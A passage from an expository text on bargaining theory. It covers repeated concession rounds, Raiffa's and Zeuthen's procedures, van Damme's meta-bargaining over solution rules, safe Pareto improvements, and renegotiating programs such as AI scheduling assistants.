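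Repetition has a more mixed effect when the parties are generous. Let a and b both be 0.6, so that each party claims 40 cents. In a single round, X gains 20 cents by raising its claim from 40 to 60. With unlimited rounds it gains only 10, because it would have received 50 cents without raising its claim. But a single round never gives X more than the 60 cents that Y's fair point allows. Unlimited rounds remove that limit, so X gets 75 cents if it claims 80 in the first round and the whole dollar if it concedes nothing.

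Making later rounds less valuable doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that gains in the second round are worth δ times as much as in the first, gains in the third δ² times as much, and so on, where δ is between 0 and 1. With rival claims, X's total is

a + aδ(1 − a − b) + aδ²(1 − a − b)² + …,

which adds up to

a/(1 − δ(1 − a − b)).

When δ is 0, only the first round counts and X gets a. When δ is 1, the formula gives a/(a + b) again. For any δ above zero, lowering b raises X's payoff as long as Y concedes something. A small δ reduces the reward for exaggeration, but it also makes the recovered money less valuable.

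### How both parties can end with nothing

Among strategies that concede the same fraction in every round, conceding nothing is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than another choice and sometimes better. If Y leaves X any fraction of what remains, X can collect the whole dollar in free rounds by conceding nothing. If Y leaves X nothing, X gets nothing no matter how much it concedes. The same reasoning applies to Y.

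If both follow it, X names (1, 0) and Y names (0, 1) in the first round. The componentwise minimum is (0, 0), where they began, so the procedure stops. No deal and a full division of the dollar are both fixed points, so either one satisfies a rule of continuing until nothing changes.

Excessive generosity leads to the same result. The participant who suggested the rounds was responding to a case in which two people each offer the other the whole dollar and the money goes to waste. Repeating the negotiation doesn't help unless at least one of them changes their offer, because otherwise each round ends at (0, 0) again.

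The dominance argument assumes that Y doesn't react to what X does. Suppose Y concedes 0.4 in the first round and then leaves X whatever fraction X left Y in the previous round. With free rounds, an X that concedes nothing gets only the 40 cents from the first round. An X that always concedes 0.4 gets 50 cents. But an X that always concedes 0.1 gets 65 cents, because it gets 40 cents to Y's 10 in the first round and the two then share the remaining 50 cents equally. Y's matching gives X a reason to concede something, but not as much as Y conceded in the first round.

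### Why a sloped cap doesn't help

Yudkowsky's sloped caps penalize exaggeration in a single round, but by the formula for those caps, adding a slope to every round of a repeated negotiation can encourage it. Suppose the slope is 0.1 and a stays at 0.4. If X lowers b from 0.4 to 0.1, its payoff in one round falls from 37.8 cents to 34.4, which is the intended penalty. Y's payoff falls much further, from 37.8 cents to 4.4.

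If the parties repeat the round in the same proportions until the money runs out, X gets 34.4 parts for every 4.4 that Y gets, or 89 cents of the dollar, compared with 80 under a flat cap. In the first round, the slope leaves each party with about 5.6 cents less than a flat cap would. That is about a seventh of X's 40 cents but more than half of Y's 10, and the later rounds divide the recovered money in the resulting ratio. The slope stops X only at b = 0.06, below which the caps don't meet and there is no deal.

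The problem arises whatever the cap, under any rule that carries out a fair point when both parties name it and divides the whole dollar when their claims conflict. X could get a by naming Y's fair point, and Y could get b by naming X's. With rival claims, a + b is less than a dollar, so dividing the whole dollar must give X more than a or Y more than b. At least one party therefore does better by disagreeing than by accepting the other's idea of fairness. A protocol can recover all the money lost to rival claims or ensure that neither party profits from disagreeing, but not both.

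### The reply to the proposal

Another participant in the discussion had already considered extra rounds and raised the same objection. He wrote that the rounds bring back the incentive to play hardball when both parties favour themselves, and that parties who are both too generous already have a reason to tilt their claims slightly toward themselves. The formulas support both points, but they also show that the initial reward for a generous party is smaller with repeated rounds than with a single one.

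He also saw no obvious way to express a second round using programs that search for proofs about each other. The person who proposed the rounds hadn't worked out the details either, but suggested that each program look for a proof of a weaker statement, that the two would settle on something it ranks at least as high as N.

One difficulty is that the fallback changes. In the first round, a program whose searches fail can fall back on the disagreement point on its own. In the second round, the fallback is N, which both programs must carry out. If the search for something better fails, each program needs assurance that the other will still do its part of N. Every further round adds another deal that both programs must be ready to return to.

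Programs that announced their concessions could skip the rounds and divide the dollar in the ratio a to b. That would remove the difficulty with the proofs, but X would gain just as much by announcing a smaller b.

### Raiffa's stepwise solution

In the early 1950s, the economist Howard Raiffa proposed a procedure that moves in steps without letting the parties choose how much to concede. At each step, the parties find the best outcome for X that leaves Y no worse off than at the current disagreement point, and the best outcome for Y that leaves X no worse off. The midpoint between these two outcomes becomes the new disagreement point. The parties repeat the step until they reach the frontier or come as close to it as they like.

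Each step amounts to a coin toss over who dictates the outcome. On a straight frontier, such as the division of a dollar, the first step already gives each player 50 cents. On the curved frontier x² + y² = 1, the payoffs are as follows.

| Step | Each party's payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.683 |
| 3 | 0.7067 |
| Limit | 0.7071 |

The first step gives each party 0.5, the same as the midpoint rule when both parties claim everything. Raiffa's procedure uses that poor result as the next disagreement point, so three steps recover nearly all of the loss. Exaggerating can't help X here because each step already assumes the largest claim X could make.

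Raiffa's solution also has a continuous version, with steps so small that the parties move along a smooth curve. At each moment they divide the next tiny gain in proportion to what each could still hope to gain. Steinerberger writes this as a differential equation. If the frontier is y = f(x) and the parties have reached the point (t, y), the most that Y can still gain is f(t) − y and the most that X can still gain is f⁻¹(y) − t. The slope of the curve is the ratio of the two:

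dy/dt = (f(t) − y)/(f⁻¹(y) − t).

In his four-cornered example, the curve meets the frontier at about (0.6, 0.8), between the Nash solution at (0.5, 1) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution at (0.67, 0.67). Raiffa's original version reaches (0.625, 0.75) in two steps.

Steinerberger measures how far apart two bargaining solutions can be over all bargaining problems, after rescaling payoffs so that each party's best is 1. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can be up to about 0.37 apart, while the continuous Raiffa solution is never more than about 0.21 from Nash or 0.19 from Kalai-Smorodinsky. Parties who can't agree which of those two to use might therefore accept Raiffa's as a compromise, though the distances don't show that it is fairer than either.

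Trockel, in *An axiomatization of the sequential Raiffa solution*, derives the stepwise version from four axioms. Three are standard and are enough to determine the result when the parties can transfer payoffs one for one, as with money. The fourth weakens Ehud Kalai's 1977 axiom that negotiating in stages must lead to the same outcome as negotiating all at once. A party that accepts these axioms has a reason to accept the size of each step. A party that believes in payment according to work has no more influence under this version than under the product rule.

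The parties can still distort the shape of the frontier. In the earlier negotiation over the tariff t, the Union's payoff is 1 − t and the candidate country's is √t. Raiffa's steps lead to a tariff of about 0.37. If the country hides its dislike of risk and reports its payoff as t, the frontier appears straight and the first step leads to a tariff of one half. The country prefers the higher tariff, so it gains by lying, as it does under the Nash solution.

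Two parties can both lie and still reach a reasonable division. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied two parties who divide several goods and may each submit a false utility function. For a class of solutions that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, he found equilibria with the same outcomes as a market in which both parties start with equal incomes and trade according to their true preferences. This result does not show that the parties will reach such an equilibrium.

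### Who concedes next under Zeuthen's rule

In the Monotonic Concession Protocol, the parties choose whether to concede, but if both refuse in the same round, the talks end and both get nothing. In the fixed-point rounds, a party that refuses to move still keeps everything it gained earlier.

Zeuthen's rule determines which party should concede. John Harsanyi justified it with a calculation set out in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006). Suppose X claims 90 cents, Y offers X 30 cents, and X thinks Y will reject its claim with probability p. Holding out is worth 90(1 − p) cents to X on average, and accepting is worth 30 cents, so holding out is better only if p is below two thirds. Two thirds is also X's ratio under Zeuthen's rule, its loss from accepting divided by its loss from a breakdown. The ratio is therefore the greatest risk of a breakdown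 that X would be willing to run, and the party with the lower ratio concedes.

Let X's proposal be (x₁, y₁) and Y's be (x₂, y₂). X concedes when its ratio is no larger than Y's:

(x₁ − x₂)/x₁ ≤ (y₂ − y₁)/y₂.

Subtracting each side from 1 gives x₂/x₁ ≥ y₁/y₂, which is the same as x₁y₁ ≤ x₂y₂. So X concedes when its proposal's product is less than or equal to that of Y's proposal. X concedes just enough to make Y's ratio smaller than its own, and Y must then move.

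This makes an exaggerated opening claim useless. If Y has proposed (0.3, 0.7), X has to come down to a little under 70 cents whether it opens at 99 or 90. Y's proposal determines where X has to end up, and X's opening claim affects only how far it has to come down.

A party also doesn't benefit from refusing to concede when the rule requires it to. If X stands firm when its ratio is lower, a Y that follows the rule also stands firm, and the negotiation fails. The exception is a tie at the last step, when a party can gain by letting the other concede alone. Endriss describes a repair in which the parties then choose at random whether to concede, with probabilities that give neither a reason to deviate. Both may stand firm by chance, so the repair reintroduces some risk of losing the deal.

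The protocol also needs more information than the fixed-point rounds do. A new proposal counts as a concession only if the other party prefers it to the previous one. As Endriss points out in his lectures, a party must therefore know the other's payoffs to make a valid concession. If it knows them only from the other's report, the other can gain by misreporting them, as the candidate country did.

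With three or more parties, it is no longer obvious what counts as a concession. Endriss compares seven definitions. A strict one requires a party to improve its offer to everyone else, while the loosest requires an improvement for at least one other party. Under the loosest definition, the negotiation may never end, because X could keep conceding by promising the same spare cent to Y in one round and to Z in the next. Each of the other six definitions prevents this by putting a party's possible proposals in an order and allowing the party to move only upward, so the talks must end if there are finitely many proposals.

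### Claims that the parties can revise

Allowing parties to revise their claims weakens their reasons for restraint even when the procedure guarantees a deal. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2004), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, analyse a procedure with four stages:

1. Both parties state claims.
2. Each states its resistance, which is the probability that it will walk away if the other rejects its compromise and insists on its original claim.
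3. The party with the lower resistance proposes a compromise.
4. The other party accepts it or issues an ultimatum for its original claim, at the risk of getting nothing.

How much a party claims in the first stage depends on how much it can revise that claim in the third. If revision is impossible, a party with a more modest claim is in a stronger position to impose it, so both parties compete for that position and reach the Nash solution. If any revision is possible, both make the largest claim they can and then scale their claims down in the same proportion, which leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

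When Abe and Bea divide the broccoli, Abe therefore gets half the serving if they can't revise their claims and 40 percent if they can. In the second case both exaggerate as much as possible but still reach the frontier. The same claims would get them nothing in the fixed-point rounds. The outcomes differ because, in Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn's model, a party can't insist on its full claim without risking the whole deal, and a party that proposes too little invites an ultimatum.

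Their result depends on everyone, including the mediator, knowing both parties' payoffs. The mediator must also decide which revisions to allow. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn show that more freedom to revise its own claim never leaves a party worse off in equilibrium. This finding conflicts with the common tactic of limiting one's own freedom to make concessions, as when union leaders promise their members that they will not accept less than a certain wage.

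Parties that can leave at any time have another reason to concede slowly. Compte and Jehiel (2004), in *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, consider negotiations in which a concession raises the other side's payoff from walking out, and walking out wastes part of the gains. They find that concessions in equilibrium must then be gradual, because a large concession would make leaving more attractive to the party that received it.

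The fixed-point rounds have the same feature, since every concession becomes part of the next disagreement point. A party that concedes a large fraction in the first round can't withdraw it if the other side gives little in return. Small concessions limit that risk, but they delay recovering the money, which makes it less valuable if time matters.

### A disagreement point that rises in every round

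A similar idea came up in an online discussion of the ROSE value, a proposed solution for games in which players can both make deals and threaten to harm each other. Its designer wanted a rule that wouldn't reward players for acquiring better means of destruction. In some games, several outcomes satisfy the rule, and the players may disagree about which to choose.

The designer suggested treating that disagreement as a new bargaining game and applying the ROSE rule to it. If several outcomes qualify again, the players hold another round. Harsanyi had made a similar suggestion for an earlier solution with the same problem. He added that with many players, the frontier may be so hard to compute that the players keep an outcome because nobody can find a better one.

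Every qualifying outcome gives each player at least what it could expect if one player were picked at random to decide everything. In an ordinary two-player bargaining problem, this minimum is the same as Raiffa's first step. In every round, the players can therefore promise each other that each will get at least as much as it would from its least preferred qualifying outcome, even if the next round fails. This guaranteed result becomes the new disagreement point, so each round narrows the dispute. The designer expected the disagreement point to approach the frontier quickly enough that stopping after ten rounds would be almost as good as continuing forever, but had not proved this. The designer was also unsure how to extend the procedure beyond two players.

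The size of each step depends on how far apart the qualifying outcomes are. Unlike in the fixed-point rounds, a player can't keep the disagreement point at zero by conceding nothing. If it refuses to agree in the third round, the players carry out that round's guarantee, which should already be close to the frontier.

One reader objected that a single obstinate player could still threaten to destroy everything unless the others accepted its favourite outcome, even though the amount in dispute may be tiny by then. The designer conceded that nobody can prevent this, but said the other players can at least ensure that the obstinate player doesn't profit from it. When the reader asked how, the designer pointed to Yudkowsky's descending lists.

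That defence works only if the players treat the reduced outcome as final. In the dollar example with a slope of 0.1, X loses about 3 cents by lowering b from 0.4 to 0.1 in a single round. If the parties can reopen the negotiation without penalty, X gains 39 cents instead.

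## Proposing a general rule instead of a single point

A party that proposes only a point can favour itself as much as it likes, because a point such as (0.7, 0.3) doesn't show whether it was chosen on any principle. If each party instead submits a bargaining solution, a rule that picks an outcome for every bargaining problem, the protocol can test the rule before using it. For example, a rule that favours X even when X and Y are in identical positions fails a basic test of impartiality.

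Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, built a game in which each party submits a rule and the parties apply both rules repeatedly to a shrinking set of outcomes. Economists call this meta-bargaining because the parties bargain over how to settle the bargaining problem.

### Which rules the parties may submit

*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* admits only rules that meet four conditions:

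- A Pareto optimal rule always picks an outcome on the Pareto frontier.
- A symmetric rule gives both parties the same payoff whenever swapping them would leave the feasible set unchanged.
- A scale invariant rule picks the same deal whatever units the parties use for their payoffs.
- A risk sensitive rule never makes a party worse off because its opponent has become more averse to risk.

The first three conditions are the ones that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions share, and both also meet the fourth. In the tariff negotiation, for instance, the Union does better under either solution when the candidate country dislikes risk.

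Risk sensitivity depends on the usual theory of how people value gambles, in which they average the utilities of the possible results. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, used an alternative theory by the economist Menahem Yaari. Under that theory, risk aversion affects the outcome of bargaining only when the outcome is itself a gamble.

The condition also gives X a reason to hide its dislike of risk, as the candidate country did, if that dislike helps Y. The four conditions therefore limit how far a party can tilt its rule, but they don't stop it from misstating the payoffs to which the parties apply the rule.

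Every admitted rule divides a dollar equally, since the triangle of possible divisions is symmetric. The parties can disagree only when the feasible set is asymmetric, but their disagreement can then be large. Van Damme proved that if two admitted rules pick different points in the same problem, every point between them on the frontier is also picked by some admitted rule.

### How the ceiling comes down

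In every round, each party applies its own rule to the remaining outcomes and claims the payoff that rule gives it. The parties then delete every outcome that gives either of them more than it claimed, and apply the same two rules to what is left. The disagreement point stays at (0, 0) throughout.

Suppose the frontier is the line y = 1 − x/2, for x from 0 to 1. X can get at most 1, and Y can still get 1/2 when X does. This is Steinerberger's four-cornered example with the parties' positions swapped.

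X submits the Nash solution, which picks (1, 1/2) because the product x(1 − x/2) is largest at x = 1. Y submits the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which picks the point with equal payoffs, (2/3, 2/3), because each party's best payoff is 1.

X claims 1, which deletes nothing. Y claims 2/3, which deletes every outcome that gives Y more than 2/3 and so lowers Y's best remaining payoff from 1 to 2/3. Y's rule must give both parties the same fraction of their best remaining payoff, so it now requires y = 2x/3. This line meets the frontier at (6/7, 4/7). Y's claim therefore drops from 2/3 to 4/7, which becomes Y's next ceiling.

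| Round | Y's ceiling | X's rule picks | Y's rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1/2) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| 2 | 2/3 | (1, 1/2) | (6/7, 4/7) |
| 3 | 4/7 | (1, 1/2) | (14/15, 8/15) |
| 4 | 8/15 | (1, 1/2) | (30/31, 16/31) |

If Y's ceiling is c, its next claim is 2c/(2c + 1). After n rounds the claim is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), and its distance from 1/2 roughly halves each round. By the tenth round Y claims about 0.5002. In the limit the parties settle on (1, 1/2), the point that X's rule picked at the start.

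The same thing happens when Abe and Bea divide their broccoli. If Abe submits the Nash rule and Bea submits the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, Bea's claim falls from 60 percent of the serving to about 55, then 52, then 51 percent, and approaches half.

### Why the Nash solution wins

Nash's fourth condition explains the result. If some outcomes are removed but the Nash solution is still available, the Nash rule picks it again. Let (n₁, n₂) be the Nash solution of the original problem, and suppose X submits the Nash rule.

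1. While Y's claims are at least n₂, the parties never delete (n₁, n₂). X's rule picks it in every round, and X keeps claiming n₁.
2. When X gets n₁, at most n₂ remains for Y. The parties can therefore meet both claims only if Y's claim comes down to n₂.
3. If Y's claim ever drops below n₂, the lower claim becomes Y's ceiling for the rest of the game, and Y ends up with less than n₂.

When X submits the Nash rule, no rule gets Y more than n₂, and Y can secure n₂ by submitting the Nash rule too. The same argument applies to X when Y submits the Nash rule, so both parties submitting it is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. By van Damme's theorem, no other admitted rule has this property. For any other, there is at least one problem in which one party would gain by switching if both submitted it.

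The argument uses only part of Nash's condition, because the only outcomes removed are those that give someone more than they claimed. Van Damme also showed that a much weaker condition, which he called recursivity, can replace Nash's in deriving the solution from axioms. This helps answer critics who find the full condition too strong.

A supporter of Kalai and Smorodinsky can still reasonably object, because their solution measures each party's payoff against the best that party could have had. In the example, Y could originally have had 1, and nothing about the actual situation changed between the first round and the second. Yet the procedure treats Y's own moderate claim of 2/3 as the most Y could have had, and then requires Y to moderate that too. Because the procedure deletes outcomes, it favours the one rule unaffected by such deletions.

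### Raising the floor instead

In the fixed-point rounds, the parties raise the disagreement point but don't change the ceilings. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, studied such a procedure for parties that submit different bargaining solutions. Each stage improves the disagreement point, which approaches the Pareto frontier in the limit.

If each stage moves the disagreement point to the componentwise minimum of the two proposals, the example ends as it did in the fixed-point rounds. The first stage moves the disagreement point to (2/3, 1/2), and both rules then pick (5/6, 7/12).

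The two rules agree at the second stage because the remaining improvements form a triangle. A change of units turns any such triangle into the problem of dividing a dollar, where symmetry requires an even split. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* states a version of this fact for every rule that meets the three conditions the two solutions share.

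The procedures reward different choices. The table gives the final payoffs for each pair of rules.

| X submits | Y submits | Lowering the ceiling | Raising the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nash | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | (1, 0.5) | (0.83, 0.58) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash | (0.67, 0.5) | (0.83, 0.58) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Kalai-Smorodinsky | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.67, 0.67) |

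When the floor rises, X always does better with the Nash rule and Y always does better with the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Each party submits the rule that favours it, and the result is halfway between the outcomes of the two rules. Y gains about 0.08 by submitting its preferred rule instead of agreeing to X's.

When the ceiling falls, Y gets 0.5 against Nash whichever of the two rules it submits, so it neither gains nor loses by disagreeing. Y might as well keep submitting the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, in case X submits it too and Y gets 0.67. In this example, the theorem predicts the parties' payoffs better than their submissions.

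### Why the rules must be symmetric

Without the symmetry condition, X could submit the rule "I get everything". This rule is Pareto optimal, and changes in units don't affect it. When a dollar is divided, it picks (1, 0), but a symmetric rule must pick (0.5, 0.5), so the symmetry condition excludes it.

Without the exclusion, X could submit the rule "I get everything" and claim the whole dollar in every round. If Y submitted Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, Y would claim a half, then a third, then a quarter, and end up with almost nothing. If Y submitted the Nash rule, Y would keep claiming 50 cents and they would never reach a deal. They would also never reach a deal if both submitted "I get everything".

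The condition also excludes honest claims, such as a weighted Nash solution that gives X 60 cents because X did most of the work.

Admitting such claims would cause a different problem. If X submitted the weighted rule and Y the ordinary Nash rule, X would claim 60 cents and Y 50. Deletions don't affect either rule's result, so neither claim would ever change. The procedure can settle a dispute only if at least one claim changes, so it could not settle this one.

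### When both parties are too generous

The componentwise minimum and the falling ceilings can both waste money when both parties are generous. In the third row of the table, each party submits the rule that favours the other, so X claims only 2/3 and Y claims only 1/2. Their ceilings meet at (2/3, 1/2), which is inside the frontier, and both rules pick that point. X could have received 1 without Y receiving less.

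In *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, Naeve-Steinweg (1999) identified this failure of Pareto optimality. She modified the mechanism to give it better properties while preserving van Damme's conclusions, so the Nash solution's success doesn't depend on the flaw.

How much the flaw matters depends on who uses the mechanism. In the example, a calculating X would never submit the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, because submitting the Nash rule gives it 1 instead of 2/3, whichever of the two rules Y submits. The waste affects sincere parties who each believe in a principle that happens to favour the other side. A protocol meant to accommodate honest differences about fairness should handle that case well.

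### Mechanisms that favour other rules

Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's mechanism so that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, instead of Nash's, is the only rule that is an equilibrium choice in every problem. Chun's mechanism can also produce outcomes off the Pareto frontier. Naeve-Steinweg's *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2002) improves the mechanism and still favours the same solution. She supports her version by analysing the parties' incentives and showing that it satisfies desirable axioms.

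A made-up variant shows that lowering the ceilings differently can reverse the result. Each party states its claim as a fraction of its best payoff, and the smaller fraction sets the ceiling for both. In the example, X claims all of its best payoff under the Nash rule, and Y claims two thirds of its best payoff under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Both ceilings fall to two thirds, and the parties settle on (2/3, 2/3).

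Whatever X submits, Y can hold X to two thirds by submitting the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. If both submit the Nash rule, Y's fraction is one half, so both ceilings fall to one half and the parties end up at (1/2, 1/2). Y would then gain by switching to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. The variant favours this rule for the same kind of reason that van Damme's game favours Nash's. Reducing both parties' best payoffs by the same fraction doesn't change what the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks, as long as its choice is still available.

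*A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* goes further by modifying Chun's mechanism in another way, so that only the egalitarian solution, which gives both parties equal gains over having no deal, is an equilibrium choice in every problem. Whether gains are equal depends on the units of utility, as in the tariff example, so the parties must first agree on how to compare their utilities.

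Other mechanisms produce a compromise between the submitted rules. *The Averaging Mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) justifies one of these by the step-by-step bargaining that underlies it, and lists properties that no other mechanism has. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) describes the Unanimous-Concession mechanism, which yields the Nash solution when the parties hold two paired versions of an egalitarian standard. The same three economists proposed another mechanism in 1995 and published a concessions-based procedure in 2020.

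In van Damme's game, the Nash solution wins because a party that submits it can't lose to another rule. Under the Unanimous-Concession mechanism, it can emerge even when both parties believe in other solutions. Marco-Gil and colleagues judge this mechanism by axioms, so their result applies more to sincere parties with different principles than to parties who choose a principle for their own gain.

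*A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) removes the conditions on what the parties may submit. Its game admits every bargaining solution, works for any number of players, and still supports the Nash solution. It therefore avoids the objection that the four conditions in van Damme's game settle much of the dispute before anyone submits a rule.

If a mechanism doesn't keep out greedy rules, it must make them unprofitable. For example, the parties could submit any rules they liked and carry out the one whose outcome has the larger product of payoffs. "I get everything" would have a product of zero in the dollar example, so it would lose to any rule that gave both parties something. But like the earlier product rule for single proposals, this mechanism has Nash's standard built in.

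### When parties can revise their claims

In Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn's four-stage procedure, the parties submit claims instead of rules, but they reach the same two solutions. They reach Nash's if claims can't be revised and Kalai and Smorodinsky's if claims can be revised freely. The example with the frontier y = 1 − x/2 shows how.

Suppose first that the parties can't revise their claims. X claims 1, which leaves Y 1/2, and Y claims 2/3, which leaves X 2/3. If X accepted Y's proposal, it would give up a third of its claim, so it would accept up to a 33 percent risk of breakdown to hold out for the whole claim. If Y accepted X's proposal, it would give up a quarter of its claim, so it would accept a risk of only up to 25 percent.

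X can use this difference by committing to walk away with 30 percent probability if X proposes a deal and Y insists on its own claim.

- If Y commits to a higher probability, X makes the proposal and offers (1, 1/2). Insisting on 2/3 would bring Y only 0.7 × 2/3, or about 0.47, so Y accepts 1/2.
- If Y commits to a lower probability, Y makes the proposal. But X would reject (2/3, 2/3), because insisting on its claim of 1 would bring it more than 0.7 on average. Y does better to propose (1, 1/2) itself.

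X therefore gets its claim in both cases. The party in the stronger position is the one whose claim leads to the larger product of payoffs, here 1/2 compared with 4/9. Each party can protect itself by claiming its Nash payoff, which leads to the largest possible product, so both end up with their Nash payoffs.

Now suppose the parties can revise their claims freely. Each claims 1, the most it could get, and commits to walking away with a probability of one third. Whoever proposes must offer the other at least 2/3, because that is what the other could expect by insisting on its claim. They agree on (2/3, 2/3), and each gives up a third of its claim.

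A more modest opening claim would now hurt Y. If Y claimed only 2/3 while X claimed 1, they would settle in proportion to those claims, at (6/7, 4/7), and Y would lose about 0.1. The second round of van Damme's game gives the same result. His procedure turns Y's moderate first claim into a new maximum, but under Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn's, Y can avoid the loss by claiming as much as possible from the start.

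When revision is partly allowed, parties moderate their opening claims to stay in a strong position, but they still need room to compromise. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn obtain a family of solutions, one for each set of rules about revision. In all of them, the threat of walking away shapes the deal without anyone having to carry it out. The parties don't choose how far they may revise their claims, but that limit determines which party does better.

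### Choosing the mechanism

If X and Y both know that the Nash solution favours X, X will propose van Damme's mechanism and Y will propose Chun's. They could play another game to choose between the mechanisms, but they would also have to agree on its rules. Adding levels doesn't end the dispute unless both parties accept one level for a reason other than its result.

Small changes in a bargaining game's rules can change which solution it leads to. Anbarci and Boyd's *Nash Demand Game and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (2011) presents two variations on the demand game. One leads to the Nash solution. In the other, the result depends on a risk of breakdown set outside the game, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the most robust. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn describe the procedure as giving each party's proposal an equal chance of taking effect if the demands are incompatible and talks don't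 break down.

A short calculation shows why the second game favours Kalai and Smorodinsky. Suppose both parties name an outcome that gives X a fraction u of its best payoff, and incompatible demands lead to a breakdown with probability p. If X demands its best payoff instead, it expects (1 − p)(1 + u)/2 of that payoff. X has no reason to do so if

u ≥ (1 − p)/(1 + p).

In the example, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party two thirds of its best payoff, so both will stick to it if the risk of breakdown is at least 20 percent. The Nash solution gives Y only half of its best, so Y won't stick to it unless the risk is at least 33 percent. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the less satisfied party as large a fraction as possible, so it requires the smallest risk to keep both parties from abandoning it.

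Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, finds a similar dependence in a model of whole societies. People in the model can impose outcomes that violate a social norm, but at a cost, and Tatur identifies the norms that a society can sustain most easily. Depending on the assumed technology for imposing outcomes, the easiest norm to sustain may be the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money. In a real dispute, part of the argument then becomes a factual one about what each party could impose and at what cost. The parties may find that easier to settle than an argument about axioms, though a party with little power to impose outcomes has little reason to call the result fair.

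The parties may also find it easier to agree on a mechanism before they know whom it will favour. Suppose they are equally likely to face the example or its mirror image. Under the Nash solution, each party gets 1 in one case and 1/2 in the other, an average of 0.75. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each gets 2/3 in both cases. Both therefore prefer a mechanism that leads to the Nash solution. In this pair of problems, a party will prefer such a mechanism as long as it expects to be favoured at least one time in three.

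Once the parties know which problem they face, the disadvantaged party would gain 0.17 by returning to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so an early agreement on a mechanism helps only if that party can't insist on choosing again.

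## Renegotiating after the first proposals fail

The protocols described so far try to settle conflicting claims before either party commits to one, but in practice the parties may commit first. Suppose X and Y each commit to demanding 70 cents of the dollar and only then discover that they can't both have it. They can still look for an outcome that both prefer to the failure that would otherwise follow.

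How much the parties can save by renegotiating depends on what they would lose if they failed to agree. If they walk away, they lose only the dollar. If failure means a strike or a war, each may end up worse off than if it had given the other side everything. But the fear of failure also restrains demands, so a party that expects failure to do little harm may ask for more from the start.

### Safe Pareto improvements

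A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. To tell whether a deal improves on bargaining, the parties normally have to predict how the bargaining would have ended. If X and Y each expect the other to back down, neither will see an even split as an improvement.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with, so it doesn't require a prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022).

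In the main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each has a commission decide whether to claim it. If both commissions send an army, a devastating war follows. The two parliaments therefore tell their commissions to send a political leader instead of an army, and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions face the same choices with the same stakes as before, so they should choose in the same way, but nobody gets hurt if both demand the desert. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other gives a matching one, because otherwise a country that still sent its army could take the desert.

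The method depends on the commissions really treating the harmless clash as a disaster, because one that privately didn't mind it would have less reason to yield.

The parties can also simulate the conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between AI systems, describes this version in its April 2026 research agenda. The parties bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if talks fail, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Suppose X and Y would each spend 30 cents fighting over the dollar, and X would win 60 percent of the time. Fighting would leave X with 30 cents on average and Y with 10. If they give the dollar to the simulated winner instead, X averages 60 cents and Y 40.

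X and Y still have to agree on the simulation, so their original dispute over fairness can recur at this stage. X may insist on odds that reflect its military strength, while Y accepts only a coin toss. If neither gives way, they fight after all. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

### Programs that carry a second offer

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies renegotiation between programs that read each other's code. Each program contains a default program, which makes the opening demand, and instructions for replacing a bad result with a better one.

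In the scheduling example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. If both assistants' programs also contain the instruction "replace any mismatch with slot 3", each principal gets 1.

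This simple version works only if both programs name the same replacement. To make a match more likely, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes:

1. Each program checks that the other is also built to renegotiate. If it isn't, the program plays its default.
2. Both programs work out what their defaults would produce against each other.
3. Each names a set of outcomes that it would accept instead. Every outcome in the set must be at least as good for both parties as the default result.
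4. If the two sets have outcomes in common, a shared selection rule picks one that is Pareto optimal among them. If they have none, the default result stands.

In the example where X and Y each demand 70 cents, both get nothing if there is no deal. A natural set for X contains every outcome that gives Y no more than some maximum, and Y's set can limit X's share in the same way. The outcome then depends on the two maximums.

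| Most that X will let Y have | Most that Y will let X have | Result after renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | nothing for either |
| 30 cents | 30 cents | 30 cents each, 40 wasted |
| 50 cents | 30 cents | 30 cents for X, 50 for Y, 20 wasted |
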